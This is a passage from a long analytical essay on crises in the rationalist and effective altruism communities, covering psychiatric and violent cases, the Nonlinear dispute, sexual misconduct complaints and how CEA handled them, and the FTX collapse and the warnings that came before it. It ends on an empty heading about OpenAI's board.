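If this is right, ordinary things protect most rationalists: jobs that produce visible results, friends who have never read the Sequences, and modest hopes of what a workshop can do. The former CFAR employee who stayed close to friends and family outside the movement fits that description. The writer Aella gave more credit to the community, arguing that established rationalist groups have excellent norms and that trouble comes when a strong leader takes an isolated subgroup away and gives it new norms.

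LaSota's group fits Aella's description well. MIRI does not, because it was one of the community's central institutions, and Taylor called the claim "definitely false" for that reason. Outside ties seem a better explanation than good norms, since they can account for both cases. This explanation would be stronger if someone had compared people who broke down with colleagues who stayed well, but nobody seems to have done so.

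### Is the rate unusually high?

At least four people close to MIRI and CFAR, including Taylor, went into psychiatric institutions. Roughly 1% of American adults spend time as psychiatric inpatients each year. If that circle had 200 members, which is only a guess, that rate would predict about two inpatients a year, and four over several years would be unremarkable.

Psychosis is far rarer. About 30 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, so a group of 200 would have a new case about once every 17 years, or perhaps every eight if young adults have twice the usual risk. Even three cases around 2017 would be well above the number expected by chance. Drug use could explain some of the excess, and so could recruitment, if already vulnerable people are more likely to join an intense group. Taylor's list is also incomplete, because she could count only the cases she had heard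 about.

The violence involves very few people. LaSota and eight others either face charges over these events or died in them as LaSota's associates. That is about one in a thousand if the two movements together have 10,000 members. Leverage employed a few dozen people, most of whom have never publicly described their experience.

Four of the six deaths were killings of people outside the group. Ten thousand average Americans would commit two or three homicides in four years, so four isn't far above average, but well-educated people with good incomes commit far fewer. In the 1960s, Students for a Democratic Society had up to 100,000 members, and a few hundred of them joined its violent offshoot, Weatherman, a share at least as large as LaSota's group drew from the rationalists. This comparison is unfair in one respect, because people remember the movements that turned violent and forget the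 many that didn't. All the alleged killings here also involve a single group, which isn't enough to estimate how often rationalists produce others like it.

### How far this reaches AI safety organisations

MIRI was the only organisation in these accounts whose main work was AI safety research. CFAR was closely connected to it. One commenter described CFAR as about 60% a recruiting ground for MIRI, and another said this had been true for several years but no longer was. Leverage studied psychology, and LaSota's associates had no safety research programme that anyone else took up.

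Taylor's account is therefore the most informative about AI safety organisations. It is evidence that a small organisation made it hard for at least one researcher to disagree or ask for help, by asking staff to keep secrets for humanity's sake and drawing them from one circle of friends. Other organisations that work in the same way could have the same problem, even if nobody there has heard of debugging. The account is weak evidence about a university laboratory or a government institute whose staff have friends unconnected to their work.

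AI safety organisations did not commit the killings. LaSota's group protested against MIRI and CFAR, and CFAR had stopped inviting her years before anyone died. But the group formed among people who met through the rationalist community, and it adopted some of that community's ideas. CFAR's staff noticed LaSota's behaviour early, but a committee overruled their first attempt to keep her out.

Excluding her may also have done harm. Taylor argues that people with the strangest fears got sicker when the community pushed them aside, because only others with similar fears would still listen. An organisation has good reason to stop inviting someone who frightens its staff, but it could still make sure that the person has a doctor, or an old friend from outside the movement, who will stay in touch.

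## Complaints about colleagues and employers, and who hears them

CFAR's staff could at least stop inviting someone who worried them. An employee with a complaint about a founder is in a weaker position, especially if they live in the founder's house and will soon apply to the founder's friends for grants. They may tell only a friend, though some go to a small team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and a few eventually post their accounts online.

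### The Nonlinear dispute

Nonlinear is a small incubator for AI safety projects. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded it in 2021 and ran it with Spartz's brother. The three lived together and moved between rented homes in different countries once or twice a month. Staff either worked remotely or lived with them.

In March 2023 Woods visited an office for safety researchers and rationalists. Ben Pace, who handled admissions there, had received good references but also a warning that former employees felt exploited and were afraid to say so. Pace let the visit go ahead because a rule that bans people on the basis of vague anonymous reports is easy to abuse. When a second person raised the same concern, Pace started asking questions. The inquiry took 100 to 200 hours and included interviews with 10 to 15 people.

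Pace published the result, *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, in September 2023. It centres on two former employees, whom Pace calls Alice and Chloe. They said the founders had advised them not to spend time with "low value people", including their own families, and had refused to let them live separately. They also said they feared retaliation if they complained. Alice spent much of her last two months with less than €1,000 in the bank. She had expected a project of her own, with a $100,000 budget, to give her more independence, and resigned when she learned that Nonlinear would hold the money and she would have to ask for it.

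Pace told readers that much of this came from a deliberate search for negative information and that they should allow for that. Pace had Alice's and Chloe's permission to publish, and put the concerns to the founders in a three-hour call. The founders asked for another week to collect evidence, but Pace published without waiting, and promised Alice and Chloe $5,000 each for their time and courage. Newspapers usually avoid paying sources because readers may suspect that the money affected the story.

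Nonlinear soon said that it disputed 85 claims, and it published its full reply in December. *Nonlinear's Evidence* (Woods, 2023) called Pace's post well-intentioned but based mostly on complaints from two of 21 employees. Pace had counted about seven employees and interns. According to Woods, the two complainants had wanted more money and felt isolated and persecuted, and one of them had a history of accusing employers and others of abuse.

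Both sides agree that Alice and Chloe lived and travelled with the founders, who covered their living costs and paid them about $1,000 a month in cash. Alice doesn't claim that Nonlinear failed to pay her. The two sides disagree about what the whole package was worth and whether Alice's pay began in February or April. Pace couldn't settle the start date because there was no formal record. Alice, a vegan, said nobody would fetch food she could eat when she had covid in Puerto Rico, while the founders said they had bought her vegan burgers.

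Alice's reliability is the most bitterly disputed point. The founders told Pace that Alice was a liar who could ruin them with false accusations. Pace replied that Alice had readily shared texts and bank details, and that Chloe, whom Woods had described as "fine", reported much the same treatment. That is a good reason not to dismiss the whole account, but the two women had worked together and talked, so they aren't fully independent witnesses.

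Many readers thought Pace had published too soon. Zerner's *Nonlinear (org)* (2023), LessWrong's index of the dispute, includes a long critique by the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains, subtitled "How the Nonlinear Investigation Went Wrong". The critique had a score of 188, compared with 323 for Pace's post and 104 for Woods's reply. The critics have a point, because a receipt or a text message can settle whether someone bought a burger, and another week would have been a short delay after six months of work. But Pace believed that the founders had intimidated the women into silence, so a delay may have looked risky. A week also wouldn't have been long enough for the full reply, which took three months.

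No court or independent inquiry has ruled on any of this. But it is clear from the undisputed facts that the workplace was risky, because anyone who fell out with the founders would lose their job and their home together. One commenter argued that the community should stop blaming only individual character, because it had tolerated such arrangements until one failed.

### The TIME investigation

In February 2023, TIME published an investigation of effective altruism in which seven women described experiences ranging from harassment to sexual assault. The reporter interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts against documents and with people they had told soon afterwards. The women thought the movement was partly to blame, because it was mostly male and men who controlled jobs and funding felt free to pursue younger women. Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre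 for Effective Altruism, replied that sexual misconduct happens throughout society and that it is hard to distinguish a problem with the community from a problem with the Bay Area in general.

In one case, two women accused a man who helped run a San Francisco group house where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. He denied both accusations. In a shared document where the residents discussed what to do, one wrote that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and that this implied a 27% to 96% chance of living with someone who had done something horrible.

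For a household of 31, the arithmetic correctly gives the chance that at least one of that many randomly chosen people has committed an assault. But the residents needed to know how likely it was that this man had, given what two women who knew him had said.

The household then brought in a mediator, who recommended that both the man and the woman who had taken up the complaint step down, but only the man did. In a separate case, the mediator was romantically involved with the accused man. She told TIME that she hadn't considered that case an official mediation, that she believed all the women and that she hadn't handled everything perfectly.

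Belief in extreme stakes may also discourage complaints. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, a forum post about a March 2023 news report, quotes a woman who asked around about stories of misconduct by male leaders. She recalled that her peers treated the allegations as small flaws that mattered little compared with an AI apocalypse. This is one person's recollection, but we would expect such excuses if that belief loosens people's standards.

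### A resignation and a review

One woman told TIME about an influential man who steered promising students towards sought-after jobs. He had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview, and she was surprised to find she would be staying in his home. When she arrived, she said, he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her.

TIME didn't name him, but Wise identified him to the boards of Effective Ventures (EV), then CEA's parent organisation, as Owen Cotton-Barratt, a member of the British board. He resigned on 11 February. Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues wrote in *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation* that his account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but that he accepted he had made significant mistakes in this case and regretted his behaviour in others.

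The woman reported the incident to Wise in 2021, several years after it happened. Wise told her that Cotton-Barratt was a friend, but neither woman could think of anyone better to deal with the report. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues, and he apologised. The woman wrote that she was relieved. But Wise didn't give enough thought to Cotton-Barratt's seat on the board of the charity that employed Wise, or to his influence over other people's funding and careers. When asked whether Cotton-Barratt would have left the board without the TIME article, Wise said she hoped so but wasn't sure.

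EV's boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate. In January 2024 EV reported that Cotton-Barratt had expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women on multiple occasions, including some after Wise had told him that such behaviour was inappropriate. The investigation also found that in at least one case he had kept contacting a woman after she asked him to stop. He said this finding confused him. The boards banned him from EV's activities for two years from his resignation and required him to take training on sexual misconduct. He called the overall impression "broadly accurate", said his actions had been wrong and harmful, and accepted the restrictions.

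The boards had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, but they criticised a process that let one person decide almost alone. The process had no rule for passing a case to a colleague or telling the board. Wise's manager, Nicole Ross, knew only part of the story. Ross later wrote that examining the case more closely would probably have led to different decisions and prevented some harm. The boards considered disciplining members of the team, but decided that neither the members' intentions nor the effects of their mistakes justified it.

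The review was only partly independent. The law firm reported to the boards, which wrote the public summary themselves and kept the full report private to protect the women's anonymity. The boards warned readers to give their conclusions less weight for that reason.

### How the Community Health team works

Wise belonged to CEA's Community Health team, which aims to deal with problems that could hold the movement back. Anyone can report a concern through an online form, anonymously if they wish. The team's forum profile, *Community health team*, encourages even minor reports, because several small incidents can reveal a pattern. People can also choose which team member to write to, so that a friend of the accused doesn't see the message.

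A caseworker asks what the complainant wants to happen and whether the team may speak to the accused. If the complainant agrees, the caseworker hears the other side. The two people often agree on the basic facts but interpret them differently, and sometimes the caseworker only needs to pass on an apology. If the complainant refuses, the caseworker has to decide without hearing the accused. If three people complain about the same man and none of them wants him to know, the team may keep him away from conferences and tell him it can't explain why. This may be unfair to him, but doing nothing would be unfair to everyone else if the complaints are true.

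The team can also advise someone to change their behaviour, warn local organisers, employers or funders, and, very rarely, warn the public. It can't force anyone to answer questions or produce documents, and it can't evict or dismiss anyone. It usually won't act against a complainant's wishes. In one case, a survivor of sexual assault was already in a restorative justice programme with the person responsible and didn't want that person removed or named. The caseworker met the person responsible and promised to warn others if it happened again.

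Even at conferences, the role of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team is informal. In *What does “community health” mean?*, the team says it isn't responsible for admissions but often gives input on them. After Pace published *Notes on an investigation*, a follow-up to the Nonlinear post, a manager agreed that the team was not "the EA police" but disagreed that it rarely used what it knew.

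The team's members have other roles that create conflicts of interest. They work for CEA, so a complaint about CEA's leaders is a complaint about their employer. They also advise funders. A private warning can protect future employees, but an applicant who loses a grant because of one may never learn the reason. In *Jsevillamol's Shortform*, the forum user jsevillamol called the team well-intentioned but sometimes "downright incompetent". The user wanted to remove anyone on the team who also advised a fund, and to hire credentialed specialists in human resources and mental health.

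### What the numbers can show

Wise told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. The team's list for about a year around 2021 contains a similar number. In three of those cases the team excluded someone from a conference or an online group, and three others involved advice to a funder.

If the community has 10,000 members, 20 complaints a year is one for every 500 people. This is not a rate of harassment, because it omits unreported harassment and includes complaints about other things. It could also rise while behaviour improved, if more people trusted the team enough to complain. Wise's impression was that effective altruism is much like other communities, while the women in the TIME article thought it was worse. Testing this would require a survey that asked members and a comparison group the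 same questions about specific experiences and reported men's and women's answers separately.

In the movement's surveys, respondents' average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 out of 10 in December 2023 and January 2024, down from 6.99 at the end of 2022, shortly after FTX collapsed (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, 2024). The TIME article, Cotton-Barratt's resignation and the Nonlinear dispute all came between the two surveys, but the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

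The change among women could also be larger than the average. In a 2020 survey, more than 70% of members were men, so if women are 30% of respondents, a fall of about 0.7 points among women alone would produce the same overall decline. People who left in disgust probably would not have answered.

### Human resources, professional bodies and courts

Critics often say that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) should have left such complaints to professionals. The alternatives to CEA have different powers, and none of them can deal with everything that happens in a community where people live, work and date together.

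| Who hears the complaint | Power over whom | Strongest measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Health team | People who want to attend events or need a recommendation | Recommending exclusion or warning others | It relies on consent, and its staff may know both people |
| Human resources department | The employer's own staff | Discipline or dismissal | It works for the employer |
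| Professional body | Its members | Expulsion, which can end a career in a licensed profession | AI safety researchers don't need a licence |
| Court | Anyone within its jurisdiction | Compelling evidence, awarding damages or, in criminal cases, imprisonment | It is slow, expensive and usually public |

A human resources department would have had no authority over the San Francisco house, and a later case at CEA shows that such a department can also fail inside an office. Frances Lorenz, who worked on CEA's conferences, was raped in 2024 by someone unconnected with her work. That November, according to *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Lorenz, 2026), a colleague she calls Riley sent human resources, the chief executive and others a long document that included a sexualised account of the rape and speculation about her mental health. At least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 staff eventually had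 access to it.

Lorenz learned of the document only because one of the recipients told her informally. The Community Health team tried to help but, as she understands it, CEA told the team to stay out of a human resources matter. Nothing happened for nine months, until she made a formal complaint. Outside lawyers decided that she had suffered harassment, yet CEA expected her to keep working in the same office as Riley and suggested measures such as separate walking routes and mealtimes. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second investigator then concluded that she had suffered sexual harassment under British equality law and that CEA hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

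CEA's chief executive apologised publicly and explained that Riley had written the document to complain about a colleague. Managers had focused on keeping the complaint confidential, he said, when they should also have investigated what it said about Lorenz. Lorenz accepts that they didn't knowingly allow harassment, and the second investigator found no evidence that they had. But she found it hard to believe that following procedure too closely could explain so much inaction. By the end of the appeal, Riley had left and Lorenz had received a settlement that allowed her to speak publicly. She can't tell whether CEA changed its response because of the investigator's findings or because she planned to publish.

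People who have been harassed elsewhere also want to report to someone outside the chain of command. *Sexual harassment at work* (Freyd, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 American workers, most of them in the service industry around San Francisco. They favoured an independent body to take reports, clear rules, and practical protection for victims. The sample is small and everyone in it had experienced harassment, but a complaints system has to persuade such people to use it.

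Organisations with no connection to effective altruism have also brought in outsiders. After a former insider made public allegations about it, the BCI, a professional institute, hired a law firm. According to the BCI's *External Review*, the lawyers interviewed 12 people, about as many as Pace did, and spent about 290 hours, compared with Pace's 100 to 200. Their procedure also differed from Pace's, in that they applied the civil standard of proof (whether a claim is more likely true than not) and the board had no say over their methods or findings.

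Bringing in outsiders to handle complaints doesn't guarantee a quick or complete answer. NCVO, which represents British charities, received ten complaints that included harassment and race discrimination. Singh explains in *Statement from NCVO chair, Priya Singh, on the outcomes of investigations* that NCVO waited for a restructuring to finish before it began investigating, then appointed two independent investigators. A panel made up of trustees and an independent member upheld several of the complaints, but some never reached a conclusion. Charities outside effective altruism evidently have trouble with complaints too, so the movement can't fully explain what went wrong at CEA.

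A court could have resolved more of the Nonlinear dispute, because it can question witnesses under oath and order each side to disclose messages. But someone with €700 in the bank can't easily pay a lawyer, and a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof than exclusion from a conference. A conference can reasonably exclude someone a court wouldn't convict, as long as the decision is reviewed by someone who is neither a friend nor a rival of that person.

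### Reforms by 2026

After the Cotton-Barratt review, EV's boards ordered the Community Health team to write rules on conflicts of interest and on when to alert senior managers, and had lawyers check them. The team now has enough staff to hand cases over more easily. In one difficult case, two caseworkers wrote down their proposals separately before comparing them, which makes one person's friendship less likely to decide the outcome. The boards also started asking the team about candidates before appointing directors. Robinson's *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) describes wider changes at EV, including new policies on whistleblowing and harassment.

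Riley's document began circulating the month after Robinson published that account. The Community Health team at least tried to intervene, but managers told it to stay out, and its new rules didn't help after that. CEA has since hired an experienced human resources manager and adopted a policy on personal relationships at work. Lorenz welcomes the hire but doubts that policies were ever the problem, because several people who received the document were official contacts for reporting harassment.

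Some other groups have written their own rules. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, has a *Sexual harassment policy* that sets out responses ranging from an informal conversation to a permanent ban. It also lets people bring a companion to any discussion of their report. Many of PauseAI's supporters are volunteers who would not be covered by a human resources department.

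In October 2026 Lorenz and two colleagues began collecting accounts of harassment and discrimination, particularly in AI safety. Lorenz's *Discrimination in AI safety* (2026) explains that they will record incidents in confidential calls and share nothing without permission. These reports can't show how common harassment is, because people choose whether to come forward, but they could show where complaints systems fail. The three plan to ask Coefficient Giving and other large funders to require minimum standards from the organisations they support.

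A funder can withhold money from an organisation that ignores complaints, a power the Community Health team has never had. But employees may hesitate to report a problem if they think their colleagues could lose a grant as a result. Funders could reduce that fear by judging organisations on how they handle complaints instead of how many they receive, and by paying for an outside investigator whom neither the funder nor the employer can dismiss during a case.

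## The FTX collapse and the warnings before it

A funder can make organisations take complaints seriously, but this power doesn't help when the complaint is about the funder. In 2018 people who had worked for Sam Bankman-Fried complained about him to leaders of effective altruism. By 2022 he was one of the movement's largest donors, and his company, FTX, collapsed that November.

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Unlike a bank, which can lend out deposits, FTX was supposed to keep its customers' money available, and Bankman-Fried assured them that it did. When a balance sheet leaked from Alameda Research, his trading firm, worried customers tried to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them. Bankman-Fried had stolen $8 billion from them, according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026). A jury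 convicted him of fraud and money laundering in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, finding that the evidence proved he had reassured customers while transferring billions for his own use and falsifying records to hide it (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). He had pleaded not guilty, and applied for a presidential pardon days before the ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026).

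Bankman-Fried had belonged to the movement for about a decade. He was a student when William MacAskill met him in Boston in 2012 or 2013, and they discussed "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried went to work for a trading firm and became one of the four largest donors to 80,000 Hours. He later worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) for about two months and sat on its board until 2019. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership*, a long critique posted on the movement's forum in July 2024, complains that leaders rarely mentioned these ties after the collapse. Its author could find only one acknowledgement of the board seat by any of them, in a footnote.

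### The split at Alameda

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda in autumn 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run CEA. They planned to give half the profits to effective altruist causes, and nearly all the early staff came from the movement. The first money also came from the movement, including a loan of $110 million in cryptocurrency from Jaan Tallinn, who also funds AI safety. Sources told TIME for its March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, that other investors would have taken months to provide anything close to that sum and would never have offered such good terms.

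The firm was soon in trouble. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that the staff didn't know how much money they had and had no clear record of their trades. In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned, and threatened to leave if he didn't. A document they prepared for the meeting accused him of gross negligence, "misreporting numbers" and failing to tell investors about poor results. He refused, and the four executives left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

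One employee who left that spring remembers Bankman-Fried as a bad chief executive, but less sinister than the man TIME described. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* describes a manager who never prepared for a meeting and played video games instead of talking. Still, Alameda paid the employee in cash for shares they had discussed but never put in a contract, and Bankman-Fried didn't mind when the employee advised applicants not to join. Another former colleague told TIME that Bankman-Fried had threatened to destroy anyone who challenged him and had said the movement's leaders would take his word over theirs. Both accounts could be true, since he may have treated a junior employee more gently than a rival for control.

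### Who heard what

TIME based its account on interviews with seven people and on documents from the time. The philosopher Nick Beckstead later ran Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky was then a head of Open Philanthropy. Lawyers discouraged MacAskill from speaking publicly for about a year after the collapse, and he answered in detail only in April 2024, in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024). The table also includes later warnings, one from a commenter on that post and another from a New Yorker report quoted in the July 2024 critique.

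| When | Reported warning | Who reportedly received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From spring 2018 | Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had broken a promise to share ownership of Alameda and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates | MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky | MacAskill recalls hearing that he was reckless and a bad manager. Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, and Karnofsky didn't reply to them |
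| By late 2018 | He was untrustworthy | MacAskill, according to an email between senior leaders | The email said that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor" |
| 2021 | FTX was taking reckless risks with its money | At least one other person in the movement | That person later forgot most of it |
| July 2022 | Someone in government was investigating him for a crime | A private Slack group of leaders | Mostly thanks for the message. MacAskill doesn't recall seeing it |

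TIME reports that Mac Aulay and others began warning leaders in the weeks before the confrontation, but MacAskill says he heard about the dispute only afterwards. TIME's sources also say they raised ethical concerns, whereas the complaints MacAskill lists are all about how Bankman-Fried ran the business. The July 2024 critique points out that MacAskill hasn't denied hearing the ethical complaints, and that his statements would be misleading if he did hear them.

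Bouscal also told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay on the phone in late 2018. Bouscal wasn't on the call but spoke to Mac Aulay straight afterwards. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), a podcast interview, MacAskill said he had since contacted the person concerned, who remembered a heated conversation but didn't think he had meant to intimidate them. He said he remembered the conversation being about something other than the Alameda dispute.

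Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that CEA's trustees had considered the allegations and taken no action. TIME reported hearing of an internal inquiry in 2019, carried out partly by MacAskill. He doesn't mention either, and says Bankman-Fried left the board that year as part of a general reform. Before Bankman-Fried left, MacAskill had asked an investor involved in the dispute whether to remove him, and the investor saw no need.

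### Bad character and knowledge of fraud

None of the people who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 told TIME that they had warned of a specific crime. They couldn't have known about the theft from FTX's customers, because FTX didn't open until 2019. Three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues pleaded guilty and testified that only they and he knew about the fraud.

The claim that Bankman-Fried misreported numbers to investors is more serious than a complaint about bad management. One commenter on MacAskill's post argued that lying to investors is practically the definition of fraud, even though this would have been a different and much smaller fraud than the one at FTX. But the accusation comes from a document written for the confrontation with Bankman-Fried, and TIME doesn't report that MacAskill, Beckstead or Karnofsky ever saw it.

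MacAskill's main defence is that the critics changed their minds. They had predicted that Alameda would fail, but it made billions. By 2022 some of them were advising the Future Fund or accepting its grants, and others were trading on FTX. One of those angriest with Bankman-Fried in 2018 told MacAskill after the collapse that they were as surprised as anyone. Several people who had left Alameda checked a draft of his account and told him it was accurate.

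A commenter replied that this evidence was worthless, because staying friendly with Bankman-Fried meant staying close to his money. That is a good reason to discount evidence from people who took grants from him, but it doesn't explain why former colleagues kept their own savings on his exchange. They evidently didn't expect him to steal their money. A few people were more worried. In November 2021, one estimated that FTX's customers had a 10% chance per year of losing money, but was thinking of hackers or bad investments, and lowered the estimate to 5% the following March.

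The warnings were therefore weak evidence that Bankman-Fried would commit a huge fraud, but they were a reason not to vouch for him. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" MacAskill has since said that he only wanted them to talk. He had also pushed to separate the Future Fund's name from FTX's, because he thought it unwise to tie a charity to a cryptocurrency company. But the fund's staff still called it the FTX Future Fund when they resigned.

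### The money

Beckstead ran the Future Fund, and MacAskill advised it without pay. In less than nine months of 2022, the fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes, emphasising threats to human survival such as AI and pandemics. CEA received $13.9 million, and Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill also advised, received $17.9 million.

Both were legally part of Effective Ventures (EV), a charity group. MacAskill and Beckstead sat on its British board. EV also housed 80,000 Hours, the Centre for the Governance of AI and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people entering AI safety. If FTX's creditors sued over a grant to one project, all the others were at risk, including those that had never taken FTX's money.

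FTX also bought $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic, as a business investment rather than a grant. Its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay FTX's creditors.

The Future Fund's staff resigned as FTX collapsed. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues announced this in November 2022 in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, which MacAskill also signed. Organisations that had been counting on the fund's promised grants had to do without the money. Robinson, who took over EV's American arm two months later, found that some projects had already spent what they expected to receive from grants that never arrived. In practice, they had spent money that EV hadn't allocated to anyone.

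EV's British charity set aside its remaining FTX funds, about £3.3 million and $300,000, and asked the National Crime Agency for a formal defence against money laundering, which protects people who suspect that the money they are handling may come from crime. It later returned $4.2 million. The British and American charities together agreed to pay the estate $26.8 million, and did so even though they had already spent part of the money. According to Longterm Wiki, this was everything they had received from FTX in 2022.

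### Two inquiries and what they left out

Soon after the collapse, EV hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read tens of thousands of documents. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, reported finding no evidence that anyone at EV knew about the fraud.

EV published almost nothing else. Robinson explains that a full report could expose people who had spoken in confidence and weaken EV's legal protection. The drawback is that Mintz had also looked for anyone whose conduct should rule them out of an influential position, and readers can't tell what it concluded. MacAskill says the firm opposed his speaking publicly during its work so strongly that it might have resigned if he had. For several weeks after the collapse, EV's staff and directors needed approval for any public statement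 about FTX. Robinson thinks this policy made it much harder for effective altruists to understand what had happened, but isn't sure it was a mistake, since a careless remark could have led to a lawsuit.

The Charity Commission, the British regulator, began its own inquiry in December 2022. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's money after the collapse. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of no wrongdoing. The report also found that nobody had to declare conflicts of interest on joining the board until October 2022, and that it wasn't always clear whether MacAskill and Beckstead were acting for Effective Ventures or for Bankman-Fried's foundation. The charity hadn't consistently followed its own financial rules as its income grew. However, the Commission found no evidence that any conflict over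 FTX's money had gone unmanaged or that a trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

Neither inquiry has produced a public account of how leaders handled the 2018 warnings. Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of EV's American arm in 2023, partly for this reason. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024), she writes that some leaders ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and then showed no interest in investigating. She called Mintz's inquiry narrow and wanted an outside one with public results.

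Robinson doubts that a public inquiry would work. Mintz's investigation and related legal work had already cost more than $750,000, and an investigator with no power to compel testimony would probably have to promise witnesses anonymity, which would make the findings less convincing. Others think an inquiry would answer the wrong question. One commenter on Kagan's post compared relying on gossip to catch fraud with a bank whose only safeguard is that its executives might hear a rumour. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that leaders were still relying on gossip, and that a detailed account of how this had failed might persuade them to stop. That seems right, and such an account could be useful even if it didn't name anyone.

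### New boards and rules

By October 2024 every director of both EV charities had left. New directors fill in a form about their investments, gifts and close relationships, and the boards ask about conflicts before every vote. Robinson says directors now often withdraw from decisions even when the rules don't require it, and worries slightly that they do it too much. Both charities also hired chief executives, a post that neither had before FTX collapsed.

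EV checks the background of anyone who gives more than $50,000 and keeps a list of people whose money it won't take. It is also more willing than before to turn down donors over doubts about their character, like those people had about Bankman-Fried in 2018. At least one project has decided not to approach a donor as a result. But Robinson doubts that these checks would have uncovered the fraud at FTX, which would have taken at least an audit by financial experts. The screening tool relies mainly on published reports and court cases, so it can miss a fraudster whom nobody has caught. Some members already worry, in *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, that a similar influx of money could come from Anthropic's staff.

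The most drastic reform was to break EV up into independent organisations, so that one project's donor can't bring down the rest. The process began in late 2023. While it was under way, Robinson ran both CEA and EV's American arm. He acknowledged the conflict of interest, but said EV hadn't found a suitable replacement.

The new boards don't show that anyone was held responsible. Robinson lists burnout, conflicts over FTX and disagreements like Kagan's among the reasons directors left. He has cited the new leadership as evidence of reform, but Kagan left because she thought there had been too little reform. Habryka asked repeatedly whether any staff had lost their jobs over FTX and couldn't find any case.

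### Did the movement's ethics cause the fraud?

Many people blame utilitarianism, the view in which Bankman-Fried's parents raised him. He once told an interviewer that he would gamble the whole world on a bet with a slightly positive expected value (the average outcome, weighted by probability). If each bet has a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, the expected value is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 times the starting value. Someone who cares only about averages will accept the bet, and will keep accepting after each win. After ten bets the expected value has grown by about 22%, but the chance that the world still exists is about 1 in 840. A person who thinks like this may not worry much about losing other people's deposits.

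The most direct evidence is Caroline Ellison's trial testimony. Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, said that Bankman-Fried didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into his utilitarianism, and that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal. She was cooperating with prosecutors and had a reason to stress his influence over her, but her testimony still makes it hard to maintain that his ethics had nothing to do with the crime.

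A commenter on MacAskill's post argued that effective altruists have committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history while making up about a millionth of the world's population. The 10% figure depends heavily on one case, since a single fraud makes up more than 10% of any list of fewer than ten.

MacAskill had feared that the trial would reveal a spreadsheet weighing the costs and benefits of fraud, but none emerged. He points to research by Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, who found that white-collar criminals seldom make such calculations. They tend to slip into crime without much thought, partly because the victims are far away and the money is only numbers on a screen. MacAskill adds that the fraud was a terrible decision even by utilitarian standards. It was, but people often misjudge the consequences of their actions, especially when they want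 a particular answer. MacAskill accepts that the movement's ideas may have contributed less directly, for example if Bankman-Fried's donations made him feel entitled to break other rules. In *A personal statement on FTX* (MacAskill, 2022), written just after the collapse, he said he had probably been wrong to treat worries about the misuse of effective altruist ideas as speculative.

Defenders of the movement often add that FTX fooled professionals too. Sequoia and BlackRock invested in it, auditors approved its accounts, and the financial writer Michael Lewis spent months around Bankman-Fried without noticing anything wrong. This is a good answer to the charge that philosophers should have spotted the fraud, but it doesn't explain Bankman-Fried's motives, since he could have deceived investors whether he was stealing for a cause or for himself.

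Bankman-Fried's character is another possible explanation. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed MacAskill for Clearer Thinking, suspects Bankman-Fried feels little empathy or guilt, and MacAskill thinks this is possible. But one man's character can't explain why three colleagues joined in. They may have been afraid of him, hoped to get rich, or believed the money would do more good in his hands than in the customers'.

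The movement's practical help is easier to establish than its moral influence. Effective altruists lent Alameda money on generous terms and worked there because they believed in its mission, and FTX told the public in advertisements that its founder wanted to do good. An early employee who had kept quiet about Bankman-Fried's behaviour told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and his friendship with MacAskill had discouraged people from speaking out if they hoped to work for an effective altruist organisation.

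## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman

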